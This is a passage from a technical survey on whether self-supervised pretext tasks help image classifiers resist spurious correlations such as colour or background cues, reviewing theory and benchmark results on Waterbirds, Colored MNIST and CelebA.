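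Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) examined the role of feature strength in *Gradient Starvation*. They proved that making the stronger of two features stronger still reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Their theorem assumes two classes, features that occur in the same examples, and a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that they don't explicitly show that gradients shrink during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one nonlinear problem that the spurious feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it.

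Pezeshki and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to penalise the squared size of the network's outputs. According to their analysis, this stops progress on one feature from slowing progress on another. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, although they had to tune four settings. Zhao and colleagues found the same penalty slightly worse than plain training on Corrupted CIFAR-10, but they remark that a good strength for it can be hard to find. Their result therefore leaves the evidence mixed without refuting the theory.

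Starvation also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on digits with an added spurious pixel. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, learned the digits better than the newer Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright, apparently because Muon learns the digit and the pixel at the same time.

Under a rival explanation, the amount of data matters, unlike in the two-feature model above. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares training to data compression. A complex feature takes longer to describe than a simple one, so using it shortens the total description only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than the difference. That reduction grows with the number of examples, so at a fixed bias ratio, more data should move a network from relying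 on colour to relying on shape.

Gradient starvation predicts when the encoder should stop improving, which researchers could test by saving copies of it throughout training and fitting a balanced head to each. Without the pretext task, accuracy on shape should level off as the loss on bias-aligned images approaches zero. With it, accuracy should keep rising, and the gap between the two should be larger for more vivid colours.

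### How much information the task requires

A different argument builds on Shi and colleagues' hypothesis that self-supervised tasks reward an encoder for describing its input. An encoder has to capture more of an image to distinguish it from other images than to classify it.

Picking out an image's partner from 256 candidates drawn at random from Corrupted CIFAR-10 takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits of information. The ten corruption types carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so an encoder that records only the corruption can't solve the task. It narrows the choice to about 26 images and finds the right one about 4% of the time. More generally, *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) explains that the contrastive loss with K candidates can demonstrate at most log K of shared information between two views.

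Encoding the class in addition to the corruption would hardly help. At a bias ratio of 99.5%, the corruption nearly always identifies the class, so the class adds only about 0.06 bits. The other 4.6 bits have to come from details that distinguish one truck from another.

The argument has a gap because these details need not have anything to do with being a truck. Brightness, main colour and position in the frame, with three equally common values each, make 27 combinations, or 4.75 bits. In practice the encoder would need somewhat more than that because some images in a batch would match by coincidence, but photographs contain many other details of this kind. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that for natural images, the information shared by two views probably exceeds log K. If so, an encoder can solve the task with only part of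 that information, and the counting argument does not guarantee that this part includes the object's shape.

Counting bits doesn't explain the benefits of rotation prediction either. Choosing among four angles takes only 2 bits, fewer than naming one of ten classes, yet rotation prediction is the task that improved Zhao and colleagues' classifiers on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

Shrinking the batch would test the argument. With only eight candidates, an encoder that records only the corruption finds the right partner 71% of the time, so an encoder trained on such small batches should retain less about the object. But small batches may harm contrastive learning for other reasons. A cleaner test would keep 256 candidates but give every image in a batch the same corruption, making the corruption useless for matching. If the argument is right, a balanced head should recover more about the object from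 this encoder than from one trained on ordinary batches. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that the loss no longer gives a valid bound on mutual information when the candidates aren't independent draws, but this prediction doesn't depend on that bound.

### Targets that are independent of the spurious feature

The case for rotation prediction rests on how the program chooses the target. It turns every image to all four angles, so each angle is equally common among red images, among zeros and among red zeros:

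P(angle | colour, label) = 1/4.

A network that detects only colour can't predict more than 25% of the rotation angles correctly, whatever the bias ratio, even 100%. Contrastive learning has no such guarantee, because two views of a red digit may both be red, so a network could match them by colour. Gidaris and colleagues also chose quarter turns because a program can make them by flipping and transposing the pixels, which avoids the traces that resizing leaves. A network could detect those traces instead of the object's features.

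However, the calculation does not rule out colour as a useful cue. Colour alone gives the network no information about the angle, but it can help in combination with shape. For example, a 9 turned upside down looks like a 6. If most sixes are blue and most nines are green, the digit's colour suggests which of the two it is, and therefore which way up it is.

The argument weakens further when the spurious feature has a top and a bottom. Whether a bird has water or land behind it is independent of the rotation angle, but the background turns with the bird. A strip of sky above water therefore shows which way is up, and the network can predict the angle without using the bird. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Computer Vision Tasks* (2019) warns that a network predicting the rotation of full images could find a trivial solution, and it uses crops to make the task harder. Some corruptions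 in Corrupted CIFAR-10 could also reveal the angle, for example through the streaks of simulated snow if it mostly falls in one direction.

*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) offers indirect evidence. In tests with two versions of the vision-language model LLaVA, estimates of an object's angle became much worse when the background was rotated too, unless the training images had included rotated backgrounds. The estimates therefore depended on the background as well as the object. These tests did not use rotation as a pretext task, so they don't show what an encoder learns from predicting rotation.

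Rotation prediction also relies on images having a usual way up. Gidaris and colleagues point out that people tend to photograph objects upright. A tissue scan has no natural top, so a network would probably learn little from predicting its rotation.

Waterbirds would be a good dataset for testing the independence argument, because its images are cut-out birds pasted onto separate backgrounds. Researchers could rotate only the bird in one experiment and the whole picture in another. If the problem is that the background shows which way is up, the encoder trained by rotating only the bird should retain more about the species.

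### Learning from the common examples

A network might also learn the core feature from the many images in which it doesn't need that feature. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, prove a result of this kind for rare classes. Their model has two common classes and one rare one. With e₁ and e₂ as two perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions, the examples are

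- first common class: x = e₁ − qτe₂ + noise
- second common class: x = −e₁ − qτe₂ + noise
- rare class: x = e₂ + noise.

For each example, q is 0 or 1 at random. The direction e₁ separates the two common classes. Both common classes also vary along e₂, which doesn't help to tell them apart but does identify the rare class.

In the theorem, τ is d^(1/5) and the standard deviation of the noise is d^(−1/5). There are at most d^(1/5) rare examples, while the number of common ones grows as a larger power of d. The supervised learner is a two-layer linear network that separates the training examples with the smallest possible weights. With high probability, the total squared overlap between its features and e₂ is at most of order d^(−1/10), which approaches zero as d grows. The self-supervised learner is trained to make the features of two noisy copies of an example agree, with a penalty on large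 weights. Its features capture e₂ almost completely, falling short by at most order d^(−1/5).

Liu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with images made of two halves. In five common classes, with 5,000 images each, the left half shows the labelled object and the right half comes from a random CIFAR-10 image. In five rare classes, with 10 images each, the left half is blank and the right half shows the object. They froze the SimCLR and supervised encoders and fitted a head to each, using 25,000 balanced images of the rare classes. Accuracy was 70.1% with SimCLR and 44.3% with supervised learning.

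That comparison probably overstates what common classes teach about rare ones. The right halves of the common images are random, so about half of them should show objects from the rare classes. SimCLR therefore trained on roughly 12,500 unlabelled pictures of the objects in the test, not 50. On more natural imbalanced datasets, Liu and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders lost less accuracy from the imbalance than supervised encoders did. But the supervised ones were still more accurate on the original classes when the training set was reasonably large.

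The idea resembles Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the gains they measured, but it applies only partly to bias-conflicting examples. In Liu and colleagues' model, common examples vary widely along e₂ regardless of their class. The self-supervised objective in the theorem amounts to keeping the directions with the most variation, so it keeps e₂. In a biased dataset, by contrast, shape and colour vary together, so the direction in which they disagree has very little variance. An encoder that keeps high-variance directions could easily drop this one, which it needs to tell shape from colour. Variation within a class, such as the different ways of writing a zero, is more useful because it doesn't depend on colour.

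The supervised half of the theorem doesn't transfer directly either. In the model, e₂ is irrelevant to the common labels, whereas a digit's shape predicts the label of every bias-aligned image. A supervised network that neglects shape does so because colour is easier to learn, as in gradient starvation. The theorem and the half-image experiment also concern what the features retain, because Liu and colleagues fitted the classifier heads to balanced data.

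A direct test would keep the same 250 bias-conflicting images and add new bias-aligned ones, raising the bias ratio. If a self-supervised encoder learns shape from bias-aligned images, it should retain more information about shape as the dataset grows, despite the stronger bias. Adding copies of existing images should not have the same effect.

### Separating content from style

The strongest guarantee comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They describe an image as x = f(c, s), where the content c stays the same when a program alters the image and the style s may change. The encoder g minimises

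E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the altered image and H is the entropy of the features, a measure of how varied they are. The first term penalises any feature that changes with style. The entropy term discourages the encoder from throwing content away. The theorem says that the best encoder captures all of the content and none of the style. With many candidates, the contrastive loss approaches an objective of this form.

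Style may depend on content, as colour depends on the digit in a biased dataset, and the theorem still holds. It does need some strong assumptions:

- An image determines its content and style exactly, and small changes in either produce small changes in the image.
- Every combination of content and style can occur. This rules out a bias ratio of 100% but not one of 99.5%.
- The alterations never affect content, and every style variable has some chance of changing.
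- The encoder has exactly as many features as there are content variables, and training finds the best solution with unlimited data.

Real encoders usually violate the last assumption. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that an encoder with too few features learns a mixture of the content, while one with too many uses the extra features to encode style, because that raises the entropy. An encoder with 2,048 features has more than enough to encode colour as well.

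In their simulations, the features predicted content almost perfectly in every setting, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. For style, R² was 0.07 when all variables were independent but 0.80 when style depended on content. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because if zeros are usually red, features that identify a zero also predict its colour. But R² was already 0.37 when the style variables were correlated only with one another, so the encoder seems to have kept some style too. To test whether an encoder has kept colour, researchers therefore need data where colour is independent of shape.

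Results on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object were less clear-cut. When the hues were changed inside the rendering program, a classifier could fully recover the object's class from the features. When colour distortion was applied to the finished picture, which is the usual method, the classifier recognised only 42% of the objects. It recognised only 28% with large random crops alone, but 97% with both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that ordinary alterations introduce new variation, which the encoder can use as a shortcut for matching views. They also stress that the choice of alterations defines what counts as content, so a spurious feature that the alterations preserve counts as content too.

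Unlike the other explanations, this one has a clear implication for the finished classifier. If the features contain no colour information beyond what shape implies, even a head fitted to biased labels cannot rely on colour separately from shape. To test this, researchers could randomly recolour each view of a digit during pretraining, then fit heads to the digits in their original colours at different bias ratios. Unbiased accuracy should be about the same at 95% as at 99.5%. If it drops as the ratio rises, the encoder has probably kept some colour information.

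## When the pretext task learns the spurious feature

A pretext task's targets don't distinguish core features from spurious ones. In the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, everything that the alterations preserve counts as content, so matching two views of a bird rewards an encoder for representing the water behind it as much as the bird. If the encoder represented both, the harm would be limited, because a new head could still use the bird. Feature suppression would be more serious. It happens when the easy feature is enough to match the views and the encoder never learns the harder one. Pretraining could then give a classifier less information about the core feature than ordinary training on biased labels would.

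### Large digits and small digits

To test for suppression, Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, placed two MNIST digits on a blank canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 × 20 pixels, while the other ranged from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80. They trained encoders with SimCLR, augmenting the images only by random cropping and resizing, and then fitted linear heads to images of a single digit. The table gives accuracy on the small digit and lists SimCLR twice, with different values of the constant τ in its loss.

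| Size of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 40 × 40 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% |
| 70 × 70 | 99.1% | 19.8% | 74.5% |
| 80 × 80 | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% |

An untrained network scores about 17%, so at τ = 0.2 the largest digits suppress nearly everything that SimCLR would otherwise learn about the small one. Accuracy on the large digit stays at about 98% or 99% throughout. SimCLR still scored about 99% in a related experiment with eight digits of equal size, so crowding doesn't explain the result. Cropping alone doesn't explain it either, because a random crop can cut out a small digit just as easily when both digits are small.

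The two digits were apparently unrelated, so suppression can occur without a spurious correlation. A correlation should make suppression worse, because a small digit that usually matches the large one adds little information for telling images apart. The supervised column is less informative about biased data. Those encoders recognised both digits, so they were presumably trained on labels for both, whereas in biased data the easy feature also helps predict the label.

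Chen, Luo and Li also stamped a digit onto each ImageNet photograph, repeating it in nine places. The more distinct digits they used, the more reliably the digit alone identified the photograph. As the number of distinct digits rose, object recognition from SimCLR's features became much less accurate, even though the alterations to the photographs included colour distortion. Supervised accuracy hardly changed.

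In their most extreme test, they added channels containing a random binary code to each image and left the code unaltered in both views. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features. Changing the loss or the batch size didn't help, and BYOL also did worse in a preliminary test. This is the bit-counting argument for contrastive learning in reverse, because the code supplies the information the task requires. Each extra bit halves the number of other images that share a given code, so offsetting ten bits takes a batch about 1,000 times as large. A ten-valued corruption also carries only a few bits, but a network can't extract it as easily as a code added directly to the input.

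### Suppression at the minimum of the loss

Better optimisation would not necessarily fix the problem. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define an encoder as suppressing a feature if the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. They proved that for any feature in their model, one encoder suppresses it and another distinguishes all its values, yet both reach the minimum contrastive loss.

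The proof assumes that the features are independent, that the number of images to push away is unlimited, and that each feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere like the one that holds the encoder's outputs. An encoder that copies just one such feature gives two views of an image identical outputs and spreads different images as evenly as possible. The loss depends only on these two properties, so the encoder can minimise it without representing the other features. A colour feature with only ten values doesn't satisfy the last assumption. An encoder that recorded only colour would give every red image the same output and could not reach the minimum loss. The theorem therefore shows that a low loss doesn't rule out suppression, but it doesn't show that a feature as coarse as colour can suppress shape completely.

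An experiment with coarse features had a similar result, though. Robinson and colleagues used images with a colour, a shape and a texture, each with ten possible values. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings and fitted linear heads to predict each feature. The encoders with lower contrastive loss were better at colour but worse at shape and texture, the harder features. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to give one that had learned shape and texture less well.

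Making the matching task harder reversed the preference. With a small τ, or with other images that closely resembled the first view, the encoders represented shape and texture well and colour badly. The digit experiment fits this finding. With the other digit at 60 × 60, lowering τ from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit from 24.9% to 88.5% and lowered it on the large one by about one point. Robinson and colleagues also proved that if all the images in a comparison share a feature, every optimal encoder suppresses that feature. Batches in which every image has the same corruption should therefore lead an encoder to suppress the corruption, but building them requires knowing about the corruption.

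Their remedy, implicit feature modification, doesn't require that knowledge. It trains the encoder as if an opponent had moved the partner's feature vector away from the first view's and moved every other image's vector towards it, by a distance ε in each case. The most damaging move is along the first view's own vector. Because that vector has length 1, the move changes each similarity by exactly ε, and the loss becomes

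−log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σ exp((sᵢ + ε)/τ) ) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity to the partner and the sᵢ are the similarities to the other images. Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one.

With τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the change has the same effect as counting each non-matching image e^(2ε/τ) ≈ 2.7 times. If an encoder already uses colour to pick the right partner with 99% probability, the modified loss treats that probability as 97.3%, so its gradient is about 2.7 times as large. This counteracts gradient starvation by letting the encoder keep learning for longer after the easy feature has nearly solved the task. But the formula doesn't identify the shortcut or guarantee that the extra learning goes to the core feature.

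On the images with three features, the method improved the readout of all three at every τ tested. Gains on ordinary images were small, with accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rising from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the features explained 61.5% of the variation in a standard measure of lung function, up from 56.6%, while predictions of breathlessness barely changed. Robinson and colleagues measured what the features retain and didn't test on data with a known spurious correlation.

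Reconstruction is another possible remedy, since an encoder can't rebuild an image from a single easy feature. The random codes used by Chen, Luo and Li degraded a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, much less than they degraded SimCLR. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proves that contrastive learning can get stuck in solutions that discard much of the input, even when the encoder has plenty of features, and proposes adding a predictive task to make the encoder keep more. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) argues that adding a reconstruction loss takes too much computation for large models. Robinson and colleagues note that earlier work combining contrastive learning with an autoencoder protected some features while harming others.

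### An alteration that changes the wrong feature

Most contrastive methods rely on augmentations to remove shortcuts, so any shortcut the augmentations miss remains available. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, built a version of MNIST in which both the colour and the position of a digit correlated with its label. They trained a contrastive encoder using augmentations that shifted the digits, then trained a classifier on its features. Accuracy on test digits without the correlation began to fall once the correlation in the training data exceeded 0.7. Their explanation is that shifting a digit makes its position useless for matching views but leaves its colour intact.

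If 0.7 is the correlation between two equally common labels and two equally common colours, the bias ratio is only 85%, much lower than the 95% to 99.5% in most of the experiments on biased classifiers. However, Wang and Jordan apparently fitted the classifier to correlated digits too, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder had lost the digit's shape or had kept it and the classifier relied on colour anyway.

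Their method does not need the right alteration. It fits a model that summarises what an image's pixels have in common, then searches for features that still help to identify the image once that summary is known. Its accuracy stayed close to the theoretical maximum as the correlation rose, but according to their analysis, it captures neither the core nor the spurious feature when the correlation is perfect.

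### Links between images with the same background

Alterations can also strengthen a shortcut. A tight crop of a landbird in a forest may show mostly trees, and so may a tight crop of a waterbird in a forest. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues capture such overlaps in the network of linked images behind their proof, the augmentation graph. The link between two altered images x and x′ has the weight

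w(x, x′) = E[ A(x | x̄) · A(x′ | x̄) ],

where x̄ is a random original image and A(x | x̄) is the probability that the alterations turn x̄ into x. The weight is large if x and x′ could easily be two views of the same photograph. Contrastive training pulls strongly linked images together, whether or not they show the same kind of bird.

Suppose there are two classes and two backgrounds, with equally many images in each of the four groups. The average link then has one of four strengths:

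- c_both, between images that share the class and the background
- c_spu, between images that share only the background (spurious connectivity)
- c_core, between images that share only the class (invariant connectivity)
- c_none, between images that share neither.

For a version of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse, the best encoder follows from the eigenvectors of the matrix of link weights. One eigenvector separates the backgrounds and another the classes. Up to a common factor, their eigenvalues are

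background: c_both + c_spu − c_core − c_none
class: c_both + c_core − c_spu − c_none.

The size of each feature is the square root of its eigenvalue, so the background is stronger whenever c_spu is larger than c_core. If the four strengths are 10, 4, 2 and 1, in the order of the list, the eigenvalues are 11 and 7, and the encoder represents the background as ±3.3 and the class as ±2.6.

Hamidieh and colleagues first use α for spurious connectivity and β for invariant connectivity, but their toy model swaps the two letters, which can mislead readers. The lemma's formulas are correct in the toy model's notation. The corollary assumes that α is larger than β, which in that notation makes the class the stronger feature, but it concludes that a classifier will rely on the background. The appendix proves only the lemma. Its eigenvalues support the corollary's conclusion if β is larger than α and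 the background has a larger margin than the class.

Even with the letters corrected, the corollary needs a condition that Hamidieh and colleagues don't state. It concerns a max-margin classifier, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap. If the classifier trains only on bias-aligned images, it weights each feature in proportion to its strength. In the example, the background then contributes 11 parts of the score to the class's 7, so it determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. But if the training data also contain bias-conflicting images of both classes, the classifier gets the widest gap by ignoring the background. In this noise-free model the encoder retains both features, so the failure is in the head. The encoder would fail only if it lacked the capacity to represent every feature, and it would then drop the weaker ones first.

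Hamidieh and colleagues measured connectivity on real datasets by training linear classifiers to tell two groups apart. They used the classifiers' error rate on heavily altered images as a proxy for how strongly the groups were connected. The classifiers used features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

| Dataset | Share neither | Share only the class | Share only the spurious feature |
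|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, two classes | 6.8% | 8.3% | 31.6% |
| Waterbirds | 7.8% | 11.2% | 25.3% |
| MetaShift | 5.0% | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| CelebA | 2.8% | 3.7% | 10.4% |

MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor surroundings as the spurious feature. On all four datasets, images that share only the spurious feature are the easiest to confuse, which must be true for the argument to hold. But this is partly just a measure of how much harder the core feature is to see. In a small crop, for example, two bird species are easier to confuse than a lake and a forest.

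### Balancing the groups before pretraining

Balancing the groups before pretraining tests whether the bias in the images is the whole problem. Hamidieh and colleagues pretrained SimSiam from random weights on five biased datasets and on resampled versions of them, made either by cutting the larger groups to the size of the smallest or by repeating images from the smaller groups. They fitted every head to balanced data, so the worst-group accuracies below measure what the features retain. In Spurious CIFAR-10, the spurious feature is the colour of lines drawn across the photographs.

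| Dataset | Supervised | SimSiam | SimSiam, large groups cut | SimSiam, small groups repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.7% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Colored MNIST, two classes | 94.9% | 80.7% | 70.1% | 75.4% |
| MetaShift | 83.5% | 42.3% | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 43.4% | 29.0% | 24.1% |
| Waterbirds | 41.1% | 48.3% | 48.8% | 48.0% |

Balancing helped slightly on some datasets and hurt badly on others. A third scheme, which matched the proportions of the validation data, changed scores by between +3.0 and −8.7 points. One explanation comes from the augmentation graph, since the lemma already assumes groups of equal size. Resampling changes how often each group appears, but a crop of a waterbird in a forest still looks like a crop of a landbird in a forest.

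Another possible explanation is that both balanced versions of Waterbirds contain little variety. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 images, and repeating the 56 images of waterbirds on land until they match the largest group means using each one more than 60 times. Yet the encoder trained on the reduced data did no worse than the one trained on all the images. Since guessing between two classes gives 50%, neither encoder seems to have learned much about birds, so that row is weak evidence about the effect of balancing.

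The comparison with supervised learning is stronger evidence against pretext tasks. The supervised encoder retained more of the core feature on four of the five datasets, by 4 to 41 points. Shi and colleagues had found that the two kinds of encoder did equally well at moderate correlations and that the self-supervised ones did far better at a perfect correlation. SimCLR did no better than SimSiam overall here, so the choice of pretext task doesn't explain the difference.

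Some of the deficit has little to do with bias. On Colored MNIST, SimSiam's average accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 98.4% for supervised learning, so it did worse on digits of every kind. Spurious CIFAR-10 gives clearer evidence of suppression, because SimSiam's worst group was 32 points below its average, while the supervised encoder's was 10 points below. Hamidieh and colleagues also left colour changes out of the alterations, which kept colour available as a shortcut on both datasets. Including colour changes, as is usual, might have narrowed the gap.

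### Pruning the last layers

Hamidieh and colleagues propose changing the network instead of the images. At each training step, one view goes through the full encoder and the other through a copy in which the smallest weights of the last few layers are set to zero, and the model is trained to make the two outputs agree. They target the late layers because *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, a 2022 workshop version of the work, found that spurious information was concentrated there, while information about the core feature was present throughout the network.

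| Dataset | SimSiam | With pruning, best setting | With pruning, mean of five best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Colored MNIST, two classes | 80.7% | 83.1% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 60.3% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The scores are worst-group accuracies with a balanced head, and those for the best settings may be unreliable. On MetaShift, the worst-group accuracy is listed as 79.6% and the average as 70.1%, but a model's average can't be lower than its worst-group accuracy. Colored MNIST and Waterbirds have the same problem, so the two figures probably come from different models. The last column is more reliable, and it still shows gains on four datasets, including 18 points on MetaShift, but a loss on Colored MNIST. In the workshop version, pruning lowered worst-group accuracy on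 MetaShift from 27.7% to 20.3% or less. The explanation given there was that indoor and outdoor scenes are harder to tell apart than cats and dogs, which would make the method's assumption false for that dataset.

Pretraining with pruning doesn't require labels, but tuning the number of layers and the share of weights to remove does. It also isn't clear that the method reduces reliance on the background specifically. On a set of ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, Hamidieh and colleagues greyed out the object in the test images, so that a classifier could succeed only by using the object's surroundings. Pruning lowered accuracy on these images from 61.6% to between 50.7% and 59.5%, but it lowered accuracy on the intact images by almost the same amount. The gap between the two accuracies stayed at about 18 points in every setting, as we would expect if the features had just become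 worse overall.

### Repainting the background

If the designer knows the spurious feature, the pretext task can vary it directly. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) does this for backgrounds. One program finds the labelled object in each training image, and another cuts it out. An image generator then creates four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.

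The pretext task is ordinary contrastive learning, except that the two views show the same bird in front of two different backgrounds. Only two of the six possible background pairs are both water or both land, so a model that matched pictures by kind of background would choose the wrong partner more often than the right one. The task still rewards recognising the individual bird, for example by its pose or colouring, which does not necessarily require recognising its species.

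After ten rounds of pretraining, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned the network with group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. All the networks in the table started from ImageNet weights.

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 70.8% |
| Group DRO on the original images | 91.6% |
| Repainted images and group DRO, no pretext task | 89.6% |
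| Repainted images, pretext task and group DRO | 92.5% |

The full method scores 21.7 points higher than plain training, but most of that improvement doesn't depend on the pretext task. The same training without the pretext task scores 2.9 points lower than the full method. Group DRO on the original images comes within a point of the full method, and last-layer retraining scores 92.3% in the same comparison.

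The group labels may explain why the repainted images, on their own, surprisingly lowered the score. Yadav and colleagues write that each new image gets the label of its new background, which should have produced about 2,200 waterbirds on land. Their table of image counts lists 280, exactly five times the original 56, as if every new image had kept its old label. If training used those labels, group DRO was often balancing the wrong groups.

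The method also needs a lot of prior knowledge. Class labels guide the search for the object, someone who knows that the background is the spurious feature writes the generator's instructions, and group DRO requires a background label for every training image. Someone with all this information could correct the bias without a pretext task.

### Pretraining against a perfect correlation

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), Zaazou and Thomas train the classifier head on data in which every waterbird appears against water and every landbird against land. A head trained on this data can avoid using the background only if the features hardly represent it, so the experiment tests the finished classifier as well as its features.

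Their method starts from CLIP or SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same type. In these encoders, the features of a bird on a lake are close to the sum of the features of the bird and those of the lake. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.66 for DINOv2, in networks of the same size. Zaazou and Thomas paste each cut-out bird onto K random backgrounds and average the features from the original encoder:

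a ≈ v_bird + (1/K) Σ v_background.

As K grows, the second term approaches the average over all backgrounds, which is the same for every bird. Its random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/K. After rescaling to length 1, the average serves as the bird's anchor. A second stage pastes the bird onto new backgrounds and trains the encoder to minimise

1 − cos( f(x), a ),

where f(x) is the encoder's output for the new picture. All pictures of one bird have the same target, so any remaining trace of the background increases the loss.

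Training on many birds with random backgrounds could also help by itself, so as a control, Zaazou and Thomas trained the same encoders on the same pasted images to predict the class label instead of the anchor. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after they froze each encoder and fitted a head to the biased labels.

| Encoder | CLIP, ρ = 95% | CLIP, ρ = 100% | SigLIP 2, ρ = 95% | SigLIP 2, ρ = 100% |
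|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Control trained on class labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Trained on anchors | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With anchors, the bias ratio hardly matters, as the theory of content and style predicts for an encoder that has discarded the spurious feature. In the synthetic experiments of Shi and colleagues, by contrast, the encoders had kept the spurious feature, so every biased head scored at chance when the correlation was perfect.

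With CLIP at a bias ratio (ρ) of 100%, most of the gain comes from the images. The control, which trains on the pasted birds with class labels, accounts for 47 of the 67 points, and the anchors add the other 20. The pasted images include waterbirds on land, which the biased training set lacks, and they come from the same collections of birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds. At a bias ratio of 95%, the control can do as well as the anchors. In classifying people by gender against stereotyped backgrounds, the SigLIP 2 control scored 76.2% and the anchors 75.8%. At 100%, the control fell to 63.5%, while the anchors stayed at 75.3%.

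The anchors do more than remove the background. In another test, Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random vectors, one for each class. The encoder still reached 90.2% on pasted images like those it had trained on, but only 11.7% on real photographs. With proper anchors, the benefit carried over to real photographs and to kinds of object absent from pretraining. After pretraining on vehicles other than trucks, the encoder distinguished cars from trucks with a worst-group accuracy 30 points higher than the original CLIP encoder's, although the head had learned from perfectly biased labels.

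The pretraining loss uses neither class nor group labels, but the method as a whole still depends on human supervision. CLIP learned from captions, and someone has to choose birds or vehicles as the relevant objects, obtain cut-outs of them, and know that the encoder should ignore the background. The cut-outs are the easiest of these requirements to relax. About 50 objects gave results within three points of those from about 5,000, provided each appeared on at least 16 backgrounds. Rough outlines lowered worst-group accuracy by only a point or two, while plain rectangles lowered it from 91.6% to 82.5%. Knowledge of the spurious feature is harder to do without. Pasting an object onto a new background can't help when the spurious feature is part of the object, as gender is in the CelebA portraits.

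## Evidence from models pretrained on other data

Classifiers built on models pretrained on large outside datasets often do better on bias-conflicting examples, but it is rarely clear whether the pretext task is the cause, because the models also tend to differ in size, architecture and training data. In the best-controlled comparison, pretraining with labels did slightly better than pretraining without them.

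### Different ways to pretrain on ImageNet

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on biased data, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet with labels, SimCLR, Barlow Twins or DINO. They judged each network's features by retraining its last layer, so the comparison measures what information the features retain.

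Supervised pretraining gave the best results overall, with the self-supervised methods close behind. Models trained from random weights did much worse on Waterbirds and FMoW, and somewhat worse on CelebA, the largest of the three datasets. The pretraining methods used the same images and architecture, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the pretext task, although the methods also differ in their image alterations and training schedules.

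The result is compatible with that of Shi and colleagues, whose supervised encoder learned from biased labels and lost the core feature when the spurious correlation was perfect. ImageNet's labels, by contrast, distinguish kinds of bird, so supervised pretraining on them helps a network learn the core feature of Waterbirds.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds get most of what they encode about birds from ImageNet, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with a ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-Large, a newer network pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, had a worst-group accuracy of 94.0% with a new head before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. That version of ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Their advice applies to pretext tasks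 too, because a pretext task has little room to improve a network's features for birds if the network starts from ImageNet weights.

### Better features under a biased head

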